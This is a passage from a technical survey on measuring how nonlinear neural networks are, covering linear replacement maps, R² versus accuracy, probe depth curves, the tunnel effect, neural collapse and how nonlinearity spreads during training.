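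The trained map did badly because its inputs were badly conditioned, meaning that the activations varied far more in some directions than in others. The variance in the widest direction was about $3\times10^7$ times the variance in the narrowest. In plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, each step multiplies the remaining weight error along a direction of variance $v$ by $1-\eta v$. The step size must be small enough for the widest direction, or training diverges, and that makes it far too small for the others. After 3,000 steps with $\eta = 1/v_{\max}$, 37% of the original error remains along a direction with 1/3,000 of the largest variance, and 99.7% remains along a direction with a millionth of it. Whipp found that the trained map needed around 50,000 steps to catch up with the exact solution.

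The exact solution has a milder problem with the same inputs. Arithmetic in 32-bit precision keeps only about seven significant digits, and inverting a matrix with a condition number of $3\times10^7$ can lose all of them. Using 64-bit precision solves this, as does working from the centred data matrix, as Balogh did, because its condition number is the square root of the covariance matrix's, or about 5,500 here.

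Some maps have no closed-form solution, such as a probe trained on labels by logistic regression or a map trained to match the model's probabilities, like the tuned lens. It helps to transform the activations before training these maps so that they vary equally in every direction. Rescaling each activation separately is simpler, but it doesn't remove the correlations between them. A quick check is to train a map on squared error with the same optimiser and number of steps, then compare it with the exact least-squares solution. If the trained map has much higher error, a poor result from the probe may be due to incomplete training.

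### R², agreement and accuracy

R² and agreement (how often the top class stays the same) measure how closely the fitted map matches the network. Accuracy compares the map's predictions with the true labels, and $\mathrm{drop}(k)$ uses only accuracy.

The rate at which two models agree is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate each one is. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) gives an example with three independently trained models that are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%, though none was trained to copy another. The paper uses a control to address this, and the same approach works for linear maps. The control is a linear map fitted at the same depth to the suffix of a second network, which is trained from a different random start. If this map agrees with the first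 network about as often as the first network's own map does, the agreement comes from the map and the network both being accurate, and isn't evidence that the map imitates this particular suffix.

A linear map fitted to a network's outputs also copies the network's mistakes, so it can agree closely with the network and still be inaccurate. Sudjianto and Burakov analyzed a linear "student" fitted to the outputs of a "teacher" model. They showed that one part of the student's error shrinks with more data, while another part, the teacher's own bias, doesn't. They also tested this on 231,521 consumer complaints about credit cards, predicting whether the customer would get money back. A student trained on a simple teacher's probabilities had the same decision cost as the teacher, while one trained on the real outcomes had a cost 8% lower.

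When measuring nonlinearity, the linear map should copy the network's mistakes, because the aim is to reproduce the suffix. With little data, training on the network's outputs can even give better accuracy than training on labels, because the outputs are often less noisy. Sudjianto and Burakov analyse a linear setting in which fitting to a less noisy but biased teacher gives lower error up to a certain sample size, after which fitting to real outcomes gives lower error.

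It's unclear how closely agreement and accuracy move together in practice. Two 2025 papers studied "student" networks trained to copy "teacher" networks. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* found that students that agreed more with their teacher on test data also gained more from copying it. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, which tested language models on reasoning tasks, found only a weak, statistically insignificant link. Neither paper studied linear maps, so it's best to measure both agreement and accuracy.

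### A high R² with chance accuracy, and the reverse

R² can be nearly perfect while the map is useless for the task. Suppose the activations at the cut are three independent numbers $(a, s_1, s_2)$, where $a$ has mean 0 and variance 99, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The suffix computes

$$(a, s_1, s_2) \mapsto (a,\ s_1s_2)$$

and the predicted class is the sign of the second output, which is always correct. (This is exclusive or again, written with signs.) The product $s_1s_2$ has zero covariance with $a$, with $s_1$ and with $s_2$, so the formula gives

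$$C_{hh} = \begin{pmatrix}99&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad C_{yh} = \begin{pmatrix}99&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}, \quad A_k = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The best linear map copies $a$ and outputs 0 in place of $s_1s_2$. The total output variance is $99 + 1 = 100$ and the map leaves 1 unexplained, so R² is 0.99. But an output that is always 0 carries no information about the class, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, which is chance. Agreement with the network is also 50%.

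Now swap the variances. Let the activations be $(u, s_1, s_2)$, three independent signs, with the label equal to $u$. The suffix computes

$$(u, s_1, s_2) \mapsto (u,\ \sqrt{99}\,s_1s_2)$$

and the predicted class is the sign of the first output. The best linear map copies $u$ and again outputs 0 for the product. It now misses 99 of the 100 units of variance, so R² is 0.01, yet it gets every label right and agrees with the network on every input.

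R² is misleading here because it weights each output by its variance, which doesn't measure how relevant the output is to the task. Weighting the outputs equally doesn't fix this. In both examples, the map explains all of the variance in one output and none in the other, so the average R² per output is 0.5, but accuracy is 50% in one example and 100% in the other.

In a real classifier, part of this problem is easy to remove by subtracting the mean score across classes from each input's outputs before computing R². This removes the variance that all the class scores share, which is irrelevant because adding the same number to every score changes neither the top class nor the probabilities.

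Both kinds of mismatch occur in language models when a linear map replaces a single feed-forward part. The first block of llama-160m, where a map with an R² of 0.96 led to a large rise in perplexity, resembles the first example. TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, is closer to the second. Whipp's best linear maps for two of its feed-forward parts had R² values of only about 0.04 to 0.07, and the median output feature had a negative R². Yet from a baseline of 19.8, perplexity rose by only 2.9 to 5.1 when the maps were used. The skip connection may partly explain this small rise, because it carries the block's input forward however poor the map is, so the result doesn't prove that most of the missed variance was irrelevant.

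### Eshbaugh's linearity score

*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) applies the same distinction to whole networks. Its linearity score $\lambda(f)$ (unrelated to the ridge penalty) is the R² between a network's predictions and those of the best linear map from its raw inputs, so it corresponds to a cut at $k = 0$. Eshbaugh defined it for regression, where the network predicts a number such as a price. As a sanity check, Eshbaugh trained a small network on the curve $x\sin x$ from $-4$ to $4$, and it reached an R² of 0.98 against the true values. The network's linearity score was about zero, as expected, because the curve is symmetric about $x = 0$ and the best straight line through it is flat.

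On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the network had a linearity score of 0.92, so a linear map reproduced most of its behaviour. Measured against the true costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 and an ordinary linear regression had 0.78. Eshbaugh reports 0.67 for the linear map fitted to imitate the network, which would make it worse than the ordinary regression.

There is reason to doubt the 0.67. An earlier version of the paper has 0.783, almost the same as the plain regression. The lower figure would also imply something odd about the network. Both linear maps come from least squares on the same inputs, so a gap of 0.11 between them means that a linear function of the inputs could predict errors of the network worth 0.11 of the variance in costs. The network's errors amount to only 0.13 in total. Adding a linear correction would then raise its R² from 0.87 to about 0.98, and it would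 be strange for training to miss such an easy gain. (This reasoning is exact only on the data used for the fit, so it is a plausibility check and not a proof.)

Eshbaugh's main point holds with either number. The linear map matched 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but kept none of the network's advantage over linear regression. No linear copy of a network can keep that advantage on the training data, because linear regression on the true costs is by definition the linear map with the lowest squared error there. The experiment also shows that the whole advantage can lie in the 8% of the variance that the copy misses.

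Eshbaugh's other experiment shows that the relation between the scores can change with the test data. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using data from areas in the middle 80% of the income range, then tested the network and its linear copy on areas inside that range and on the richest and poorest tenths.

| Test data | Linearity score | Network's error | Linear copy's error |
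|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Poorest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Richest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The errors are root mean squared errors, so lower is better. The linearity score is about the same for middle and high incomes, but the copy is clearly worse than the network at middle incomes and better at high incomes. The network's nonlinear part helped on data like its training data and increased the error at high incomes. A depth curve can change with the data in the same way, so both the fit and the accuracy drop should use the kind of data the claim is about.

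### Measuring nonlinearity without a replacement

The affinity score, from Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2023), in *From Alexnet to Transformers*, doesn't replace anything. It compares the inputs $X$ of each activation function with its outputs $Y$, while the network runs as usual. Bouniot and colleagues compute the affine map $T$ that moves the inputs to the right mean and covariance at the lowest cost, then measure how far the result still is from the real outputs:

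$$\rho = 1 - \frac{W_2(T(X),\,Y)}{\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,C_{YY}}}$$

Here $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points in one cloud must move to form another, and $\mathrm{Tr}\,C_{YY}$ is the total variance of the outputs. The score runs from 0 to 1, and an activation function that acts linearly on its inputs gets 1. Bouniot and colleagues prefer it to R² partly because R² has no lower limit. The two scores aren't interchangeable, since their correlation across activation functions averaged 0.85 in the DenseNet family of image networks and $-0.48$ in ResNets. One weakness is that $W_2$ compares the two clouds as wholes and ignores which input produced which output. If $X$ is standard normal and a function flips the sign of every value beyond $\pm1$, the outputs are still standard normal and the score is 1, even though the function is nonlinear. A single ReLU, sigmoid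 or tanh neuron avoids this problem because these functions never reverse the order of their inputs. Among well-known image classifiers, Bouniot and colleagues found that activation functions became more linear on average until 2020, when vision transformers reversed the trend. The score can't replace the accuracy drop, though, because it describes activation functions one layer at a time, and nonlinear effects in a suffix can cancel out or not affect the label.

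## Reading the depth curve of an image classifier

Most published depth curves for image classifiers plot the accuracy of linear probes.

A plateau is a stretch where moving the cut hardly changes accuracy. If it extends to the output, a linear map can replace every layer after its start with little loss of accuracy. On a slope, each extra layer lets a linear map predict the label a little more accurately, and no cut depth stands out. A cliff is a large rise in accuracy between two neighbouring depths, so moving the cut back one layer there greatly reduces accuracy.

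### Why a step does not measure one layer

The step between depths $k$ and $k+1$ does not measure the amount of nonlinearity in layer $k+1$. For example, suppose the input $t$ takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. One layer computes $u = t^3$ and the next takes the cube root, so the output is $t$ again.

| Position of the cut | Activations on the four inputs | Best linear map to the output | R² |
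|---|---|---|---|
| Before both layers | −2, −1, 1, 2 | $t$ | 1 |
| Between them | −8, −1, 1, 8 | about $0.26u$ | 0.89 |
| After both layers | −2, −1, 1, 2 | the activation itself | 1 |

The middle score is the squared covariance of $u$ and $t$ divided by the product of their variances, or $8.5^2/(32.5 \times 2.5) = 0.89$. Subtracting neighbouring scores would credit the cube root with 0.11 and the cube with −0.11, even though the functions undo each other and a linear map can replace the pair perfectly. If the label is the sign of $t$, a probe is 100% accurate at all three depths, so its curve is flat and doesn't reveal either function.

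The layers before a cliff can also do necessary work that the curve doesn't show. Suppose a network takes three inputs, each 0 or 1, and the label is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The first layer replaces $x_1$ and $x_2$ with their exclusive or, $p$, and keeps $x_3$. The second computes the exclusive or of $p$ and $x_3$, which is the label. (Each "layer" here is a few ReLU neurons with a linear readout.) A linear classifier on the raw inputs gets at most 6 of the 8 cases right, because each value of $x_3$ leaves an exclusive-or problem, on which it makes at least one error. After the first layer, its best accuracy is still 75%, because the label is still an exclusive or of the remaining inputs. After the second layer, it is 100%. The curve is flat and then jumps at the second layer, even though that layer needs $p$ from the first to compute the label.

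A rise in probe accuracy across a layer proves that the layer is nonlinear if the probes on both sides are the best possible ones, because a linear layer can't make the best probe any better. Real probes fall short of this, so accuracy can also rise across a linear layer. For example, the last operation in a transformer's feed-forward part is a plain matrix multiplication, yet Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, found higher probe accuracy after it than before it on some datasets. In a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the best probe before the multiplication got 85.3%, and the best one after it got 90.0%. The likely reason is that the activations before the multiplication have four times as many dimensions, so a probe there has more weights to estimate and overfits.

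### The tunnel effect

*The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) argues that large image classifiers split into two parts. The early layers, called the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The remaining layers, called the tunnel, compress the result and add little accuracy, so they appear as a plateau on the depth curve.

They tested fully connected networks (MLPs), ResNets, and VGGs, which are plain stacks of convolutions with a few fully connected layers on top. They trained these networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet photographs in the same ten classes. They then attached a linear probe to each layer of the trained network and placed the start of the tunnel at the first layer where the probe reached 95% (or alternatively 98%) of the network's final accuracy.

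| Network | Dataset | First layer at 95% | First layer at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-layer MLP | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the 95% and 98% thresholds both put the start of the plateau at layer 7, so the plateau has a clear edge. A linear map can replace the last 12 of the 19 layers and keep at least 98% of the accuracy. For ResNet-34 on the same images, raising the threshold from 95% to 98% moves the start from layer 20 to layer 29. Accuracy rises gradually across those nine layers, so whether they count as part of the plateau depends on the threshold.

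The thresholds are also looser than they sound. If a network is 94% accurate, 95% of that is 89.3%, so a layer would still qualify if the error rate rose from 6% to 10.7%, which is a large increase. Reporting the whole curve, or at least two thresholds, avoids this problem.

Adding layers to the MLPs lengthened only the plateau, which started at about layer 4 in all networks with 6 to 12 layers. VGG-16 and VGG-19 both reached 95% of their final accuracy at layer 7. Consistent with this, *The Effective Depth Paradox* (2026) reports that going from 16 to 19 VGG layers increased computation by 29% but added only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. By contrast, ResNet-18 needed 13 layers to reach the 95% threshold and ResNet-34 needed 20, so the deeper network spread the same task over more layers. Skip connections may explain part of this, since accuracy levelled off about two layers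 earlier when Masarczyk and colleagues trained ResNets without them.

They also trained shorter VGGs from scratch on tasks with five of the CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy stayed close to the full network's until the shorter network had fewer layers than the original extractor. For tasks this easy, the plateau layers were therefore not needed for learning either.

### What the plateau layers still do

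The trained network still depends on its plateau layers. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the plateau weights of a trained VGG-19 to their values from before training, accuracy fell severely, even though these weights had changed much less during training than the earlier ones. This is compatible with the probe results because a probe bypasses the plateau layers, while the network's own output layer relies on them.

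Within the plateau of VGG-19, the activations for images of the same class moved closer together and the class centres moved apart. The numerical rank of the activations, which counts the directions with non-negligible variance, fell to about ten, the number of classes. Differences that didn't help separate the classes mostly disappeared.

That loss matters when the network is used to recognise other classes. Masarczyk and colleagues froze networks trained on CIFAR-10 and trained new probes on their layers to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most experiments, accuracy was highest at the last layer before the plateau and fell from there to the output, even though the plateau layers had little effect on accuracy on CIFAR-10.

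Researchers disagree about how closely the plateau layers are tied to the original task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the network after each stage. When they combined the early layers from the first stage with the plateau layers from the second, accuracy on the first five classes stayed at about 92%, so the plateau layers seemed interchangeable. Harun, Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024), using ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with 50 classes in each stage. The same swap reduced accuracy on the first 50 classes from 64% to 38% with small images and from 74% to 54% with larger ones.

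The two experiments differ in architecture, images and number of classes, so it's hard to say which difference matters. The 95% threshold, which Harun and colleagues also used to decide which layers to swap, is a plausible factor because in a ResNet it can include layers before the curve levels off.

### When the effect appears

Harun and colleagues trained 64 networks under different conditions to test how general the tunnel effect is. To measure its harm on new data, they divided the accuracy of a probe on the second-to-last layer by that of a probe on the best layer for each of eight other datasets. Averaged over the eight datasets, this ratio was below 80% for 39 networks, which they call a strong tunnel. Another 13 networks had a medium tunnel, 8 had a weak one, and 4 had practically none.

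All the networks trained on CIFAR images showed the tunnel effect. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the average share of accuracy retained from 64% to 78%. Deepening a VGG from 11 to 17 layers lowered that share from 89% to 69%. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, more classes greatly weakened the effect. Adding more images per class weakened it much less. Of eight widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet, only two versions of ResNet-50 showed the effect, and only weakly. In these experiments, the variety of the training data mattered more than the size of the network, whereas Masarczyk and colleagues had attributed the tunnel mainly to networks being too large for their task.

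However, accuracy on new data can start to fall at a different layer from the one where accuracy on the original task levels off. In one network that Harun and colleagues trained on small images, accuracy on new data started to fall after layer 9, but the probe for the training classes reached 95% of its final accuracy only at layer 14. So a network without a tunnel in their sense could still have late layers that a linear map can replace. Checking for such layers requires the curve for the training classes. On ImageNet, that curve often shows no plateau in ResNets. Alain and Bengio's probes on ResNet-50 improved up to the last block, and *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) found the same for ResNet-152 on 300 classes. In the same paper, the curve for a vision transformer levelled off around its 18th block.

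Changing a single training setting can create a plateau where there was none. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the class scores at the start of training, for example by dividing them by a constant called the temperature before softmax. They recorded how far through the network probe accuracy first reached a stricter threshold, 99% of the last layer's probe accuracy.

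| Network and dataset | Normal training | Small initial scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 100% of depth | 68% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 100% | 82% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 100% | 78% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 47% | 53% |

At this threshold, the normally trained ResNets have no plateau. VGG-19 has a long one in both cases, which *Unpacking Softmax* attributes to its architecture, because it produces small scores from the start. The proposed mechanism is that softmax gives all classes nearly equal probabilities when the scores are small, so training has to make the scores grow to reduce the loss. They grow fastest if each layer's weights line up with the strongest direction in the activations it receives. The gains multiply from layer to layer, so all but a few directions soon become negligible. The later layers then carry a compressed signal that a linear map can classify from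 before the final layer.

The plateau moved by up to a third of the network's depth in these comparisons, even though the task and architecture stayed the same in each. It is therefore risky to infer from a plateau how much depth a task needs.

More recent work confirms that the shape of the curve depends on the data used for the probes. Odonnat and colleagues compared a pretrained vision transformer with copies fine-tuned on each test dataset. In the fine-tuned copies, the last layers were always the best to probe. In the original model, the last layers gave worse results the more a dataset differed from the pretraining images. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, used nearly 90,000 probes across 15 vision models and 18 datasets. The gain from probing at the best place instead of the final block's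 output was largest on the datasets where the models did worst, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

How much an intermediate layer outperforms the last one can depend on the architecture. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, tested networks on the same classes as in training but under different conditions. On a set of coloured digits, the best intermediate layer beat the last one by 16.8 percentage points in a ResNet and by 1.1 in a vision transformer.

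### Neural collapse as an explanation

A common explanation for the plateau is neural collapse. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes this pattern in the last layer of classifiers trained well past zero training error. The activations of all images in a class converge to the class mean. The class means move to equal distances from one another, like the corners of an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four. The output weights line up with these means, and the network ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

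If collapse were complete at depth $k$, a linear map could replace the suffix exactly. With $C$ classes, the suffix would receive only $C$ different inputs, the class means $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_C$. A linear map with a constant can send the corners of a triangle, a tetrahedron or its higher-dimensional equivalent to any chosen points, so some $A_k$ and $c_k$ satisfy

$$A_k\mu_c + c_k = S_k(\mu_c) \quad \text{for every class } c.$$

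This holds no matter how nonlinear the suffix is, just as a linear map was guaranteed to fit the three distinct points in the exclusive-or network. A plateau that comes from collapse therefore shows that the earlier layers have finished separating the classes, but not that the later layers are linear, since only their values at $C$ points matter for these inputs.

Real networks approach this state gradually. The spread within classes shrinks from layer to layer relative to the spread between them, as *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes. Collapse is also consistent with the harm on new data. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compared classifiers on a strongly collapsed part and a less collapsed part of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The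 strongly collapsed part had a lower error on those classes (12.6% against 15.5%) but a higher average error on eight other datasets (66.4% against 41.9%).

But neural collapse explains only part of the plateau. In *Unpacking Softmax*, the compression appeared early in training, well before neural collapse normally develops. It also went further than neural collapse predicts. The scores for 1,000 classes should have rank 999, but a ResNet-50 trained with small initial scores had rank 128. Conversely, a normally trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 had rank 99, as neural collapse predicts for 100 classes, but no plateau at the 99% threshold. Collapse at the last layer is therefore not enough for a plateau, which also requires the classes to be well separated several layers earlier.

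### Removing activation functions throughout the network

*Layer Folding* addresses the related question of how many nonlinear layers a network needs if they can be anywhere in it. Like Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff's method, it gives ReLUs an adjustable slope $\alpha$ for negative inputs and penalises slopes far from 1, but it uses one slope per layer instead of one per channel. After fine-tuning, it removes every activation function whose $\alpha$ exceeds 0.9 and merges the layers on either side. Increasing the penalty weight removes more activation functions.

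On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only slightly until about 8 nonlinear layers were left, then dropped sharply. On CIFAR-100, the sharp drop came at about 10. The limits were similar for ResNets with 20 to 56 layers and for VGG-16 and VGG-19. For example, with 9 or 10 nonlinear layers left, all the ResNets scored between 89.8% and 90.3% on CIFAR-10. *Layer Folding* concludes that the limit depends on the task rather than on the network.

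These counts are not equivalent to positions on a depth curve, because the removed activation functions were not concentrated at the start or the end of the networks and fine-tuning let the remaining layers compensate. VGG-19 could make them look equivalent, since on CIFAR-10 its plateau starts at layer 7 and *Layer Folding* leaves it with 8 nonlinear layers. But ResNet-34 reaches 95% of its accuracy only at layer 20, although *Layer Folding* reduced other ResNets to about half as many nonlinear layers. A trained ResNet evidently spreads its nonlinear computation over more layers than the task requires.

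The limits are also not strict minimums. On CIFAR-100, *Layer Folding* left VGG-19 with 12 nonlinear layers, while the probes of Masarczyk and colleagues reached 98% of that architecture's accuracy after 8.

Later methods use other rules to choose which activation functions to remove. *Till the Layers Collapse* (2024), which uses the statistics in batch normalisation layers, made 7 of the 17 layers it considered in ResNet-18 linear, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.0% to 91.1%. In Swin-T, a vision transformer, making 2 of 12 layers linear reduced accuracy more, from 91.6% to 89.5%. The selection rule may matter little when few layers are involved. *From Deep to Shallow* (Shulzhenko, Spadaro and Tartaglione, 2026) compared four rules on ResNet-18, merging two blocks each time. Choosing the layers with the smallest weights gave 92.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 before merging, and the best of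 the more elaborate rules gave 92.9%.

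## Repeating the measurement during training

The depth curves so far describe finished networks. If a finished network's curve has a plateau, the later layers may have been close to linear throughout training, or they may have performed nonlinear computation that was no longer necessary by the end. Repeating the measurement on checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, can distinguish these two cases. It can't show whether the network would have learned as well without the nonlinearity. Testing that requires removing some of the nonlinearity early and letting training continue.

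### Measuring a series of checkpoints

For a network $f_t$ saved at time $t$, the accuracy drop becomes

$$\mathrm{drop}(k,t) = \mathrm{accuracy}(f_t) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\hat f_{k,t}).$$

Each checkpoint needs its own linear maps, because the activations change as the weights do. The held-out examples should stay the same across checkpoints. Checkpoints are most useful early in training, so a sensible schedule for a 200-epoch run might be to save the network after 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

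Linear probes are a poor choice for repeating the measurement during training. They can be accurate even on an untrained network, so the drop in accuracy starts out negative. With the cut at $k=0$, the probe is the same classifier at every checkpoint, because the raw pixels never change. Fitting the map to the network's outputs avoids both problems, as long as the researcher also reports how often the map and the network agree.

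The same drop in accuracy can also mean different things at different points in training. With ten equally common classes, chance accuracy is 10%, so a fall from 30% to 28% early in training loses a tenth of the accuracy above chance, while a fall from 90% to 88% at the end loses a fortieth.

Batch normalisation can make the measurement unreliable at early checkpoints. At inference it uses running averages of the mean and variance, which lag behind the network as it trains. With the usual setting, each training step keeps 90% of the old average, so after ten steps about 35% of the weight is still on older values. *Network Dynamics-Based Framework for Understanding Deep Neural Networks* describes a 23-layer network whose test accuracy stayed at chance after its training accuracy was already high, and attributes this to the lag. Each step used 30,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images, so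 ten steps took five epochs. At a checkpoint from that period, test accuracy is already at chance, so replacing layers with a linear map would not lower it even if those layers used nonlinearity. Recomputing the averages with the weights fixed, before fitting any map, removes the lag.

### Nonlinearity spreading from deep to shallow layers

In 2024, Pinson and colleagues used partly linear models, in which only some of the layers are nonlinear, to follow an 18-layer convolutional network through training on ImageNet. They found that a large share of the layers started out effectively linear. Layers then became effectively nonlinear from the deepest towards the shallowest, which they describe as a wave-like pattern. They also proposed a way to detect this pattern with less computation, and extended the results to ResNet-50. They limited their conclusion to the networks and dataset they studied.

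*Understanding deep learning*, a TU Eindhoven project description from Pinson's group, cites a 2019 finding by Kalimeris and colleagues that a whole network computes a close to linear function early in training. Pinson and colleagues extended this work by asking which layers the finding applies to and in what order the layers change.

Random starting weights alone can make deep ReLU layers nearly linear. Suppose a wide network has no constant vectors and no normalisation, and let $\theta_l$ be the angle between its activations for two inputs after layer $l$. With suitably scaled random weights,

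$$\cos\theta_{l+1} = \frac{\sin\theta_l + (\pi-\theta_l)\cos\theta_l}{\pi},$$

and a share $\theta_l/\pi$ of the neurons in the next layer are on for one input and off for the other. For two perpendicular inputs, that share is 50% in the first layer and about 16% in the eleventh. A neuron that is on for every image, or off for every image, is linear on those images, so the deepest layers of such a network start closest to linear. Batch normalisation largely prevents this by centring each neuron's input on zero. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, so this effect can't explain a nearly linear start there.

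A depth curve shows the wave only indirectly, because the wave concerns individual layers and each cut removes the nonlinearity of all the layers after it. The table gives invented accuracies for a network with five ReLU layers and a linear output layer. Each linear map is fitted to the network's own outputs at that stage of training, so the last column, where the map replaces only the linear output layer, is also the network's accuracy.

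| Stage | Nonlinear layers | Cut at 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | none | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Middle | 4 and 5 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 52% | 60% |
| End, no plateau | all five | 40% | 52% | 63% | 73% | 82% | 90% |
| End, with plateau | all five | 40% | 60% | 78% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the middle of training, the curve is flat near the input because the first three layers are still linear, so cutting before or after them gives the same result. This flat stretch shrinks and disappears as the wave reaches those layers. A plateau at the end of training is different because it is near the output.

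The order found by Pinson and colleagues does not conflict with the result for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, because that network ends training without a plateau. It may seem to conflict with the plateaus in other finished image classifiers, since the layers that become nonlinear first are the ones that look linear in those classifiers.

A network that ends with a plateau, like VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, could still have gone through the same wave. Its later layers may have become nonlinear first and stayed nonlinear, while the earlier layers gradually learned to separate the classes on their own. Neural collapse would then let a linear map match the later layers, however nonlinear they still were. This explanation has not been established, and the early formation of the tunnel is some evidence against it, because it leaves little time for the later layers to do useful nonlinear work first. Replacing both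 single layers and whole suffixes of a VGG-19 at each checkpoint, starting from the first epochs, would settle the question.

### When the L-map stops working

The L-map, which keeps the trained weights but switches off the activation functions after the cut, takes little enough compute to calculate at every checkpoint. *Network Dynamics-Based Framework for Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, first posted in January 2025 and revised in July 2026, uses it to find when a network stops being effectively linear during training. The test network has one hidden layer of 2,048 tanh neurons and classifies MNIST digits. The experiment tracks the test accuracy of the tanh network, its L-map, and a separate network trained without activation functions.

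All three accuracy curves overlap early in training, then separate at the same time. The three accuracies also coincide for small training sets and start to diverge at the same critical size. The L-map's accuracy therefore shows when the network begins to do better than a linear one, so there is no need to train a linear network for comparison.

Part of this result may be specific to tanh, which is nearly linear close to zero. For an input of 0.1, switching tanh off changes the neuron's output by 0.3%, but for an input of 1 it raises the output from 0.76 to 1. A tanh network with small starting weights can therefore start out almost linear and become less so as its weights grow. A ReLU bends at zero, so shrinking its inputs doesn't make it more linear. A fitted map is thus a safer way to find the moment of separation in ReLU networks.

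The framework also applies the L-map to ReLU networks with 10 and 23 layers, at the epoch when each generalised best. Replacing everything from an early layer onwards reduced accuracy. Beyond a certain depth, the L-map did about as well as the full network, so the later layers could be replaced with a linear map on MNIST. These results can't confirm or refute a wave through the layers because each network was measured at only one epoch. The tanh experiment can't either, because although it measures many points in training, its network has only one hidden layer.

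Another statistic in the framework comes closer. It measures where the images of a class fall when all the training images are ranked by a neuron's input, with the order reversed if the neuron counts against that class. If the images of the class cluster near the top, the ranking is "steep", which in this framework suggests that the neuron is working mostly linearly. In a ten-layer ReLU network, the rankings were steeper in the early layers than in the deep ones at first, but later the pattern reversed. Taken at face value, this means that the deep layers were more nonlinear early in training and the early layers were more nonlinear by the end, which would fit both the wave and a late plateau.

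There are good reasons to be cautious about interpreting the first phase. Random, untrained weights also give flat rankings, so the deep layers may have learned little at that stage. A ten-layer network with no activation functions ended up with almost the same pattern of steepness across its layers, even though every layer was exactly linear. The first phase also disappeared when the learning rate rose from 0.03 to 0.37. TU Eindhoven lists as open questions whether the learning rate, the dataset and the starting weights affect the wave, and whether transformers behave in the same way.

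### Average path length

Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff (2023) asked whether it matters when a network loses its nonlinearity. Their penalty pushes each channel's slope for negative inputs, $\alpha_i$, from 0 towards 1, where the channel is linear:

$$\omega\sum_i |1-\alpha_i|^{0.5}$$

The exponent of 0.5 makes the penalty pull a slope toward 1 more strongly as the slope gets closer to 1. The pull is five times as strong at a slope of 0.96 as at 0, so channels that are nearly linear tend to become fully linear. Once a slope exceeds 0.99, the method fixes it at 1 and counts the channel as inactive. A larger $\omega$ makes more channels inactive.

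A layer can now be partly linear, so counting nonlinear layers no longer describes the network well. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff instead count how many active channels a path from input to output passes through, averaged over paths. In a plain network, a random path visits one channel per layer, so the average path length is the sum of the active shares:

$$\mathrm{APL} = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_L$$

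Three layers with 100%, 50% and 25% of their channels active have an average path length of 1.75.

Averaging path length in a network with skip connections requires a convention for weighting the paths. If a skip connection bypasses four layers of four channels each, there are 256 paths through the layers and only one around them, so counting every path equally would almost ignore the skip. The normalised path length gives the route through the layers and the route around them equal weight. A residual block with two fully active layers then contributes 1, the average of 2 and 0, and a ResNet-56 starts with a normalised length of about 28.

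By this measure, trained networks can lose most of their depth. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff reduced ResNet-56 to a normalised length of 2.7 on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy fell from 92.7% to 90.6%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.6% at a length of 3.1. Paths stayed longer on harder datasets at the same penalty. Accuracy fell much more on ImageNet. *On the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (Mehmeti-Göpel, 2024) reports just over 61% for a ResNet-50 with a length below 3.5, compared with about 76% normally.

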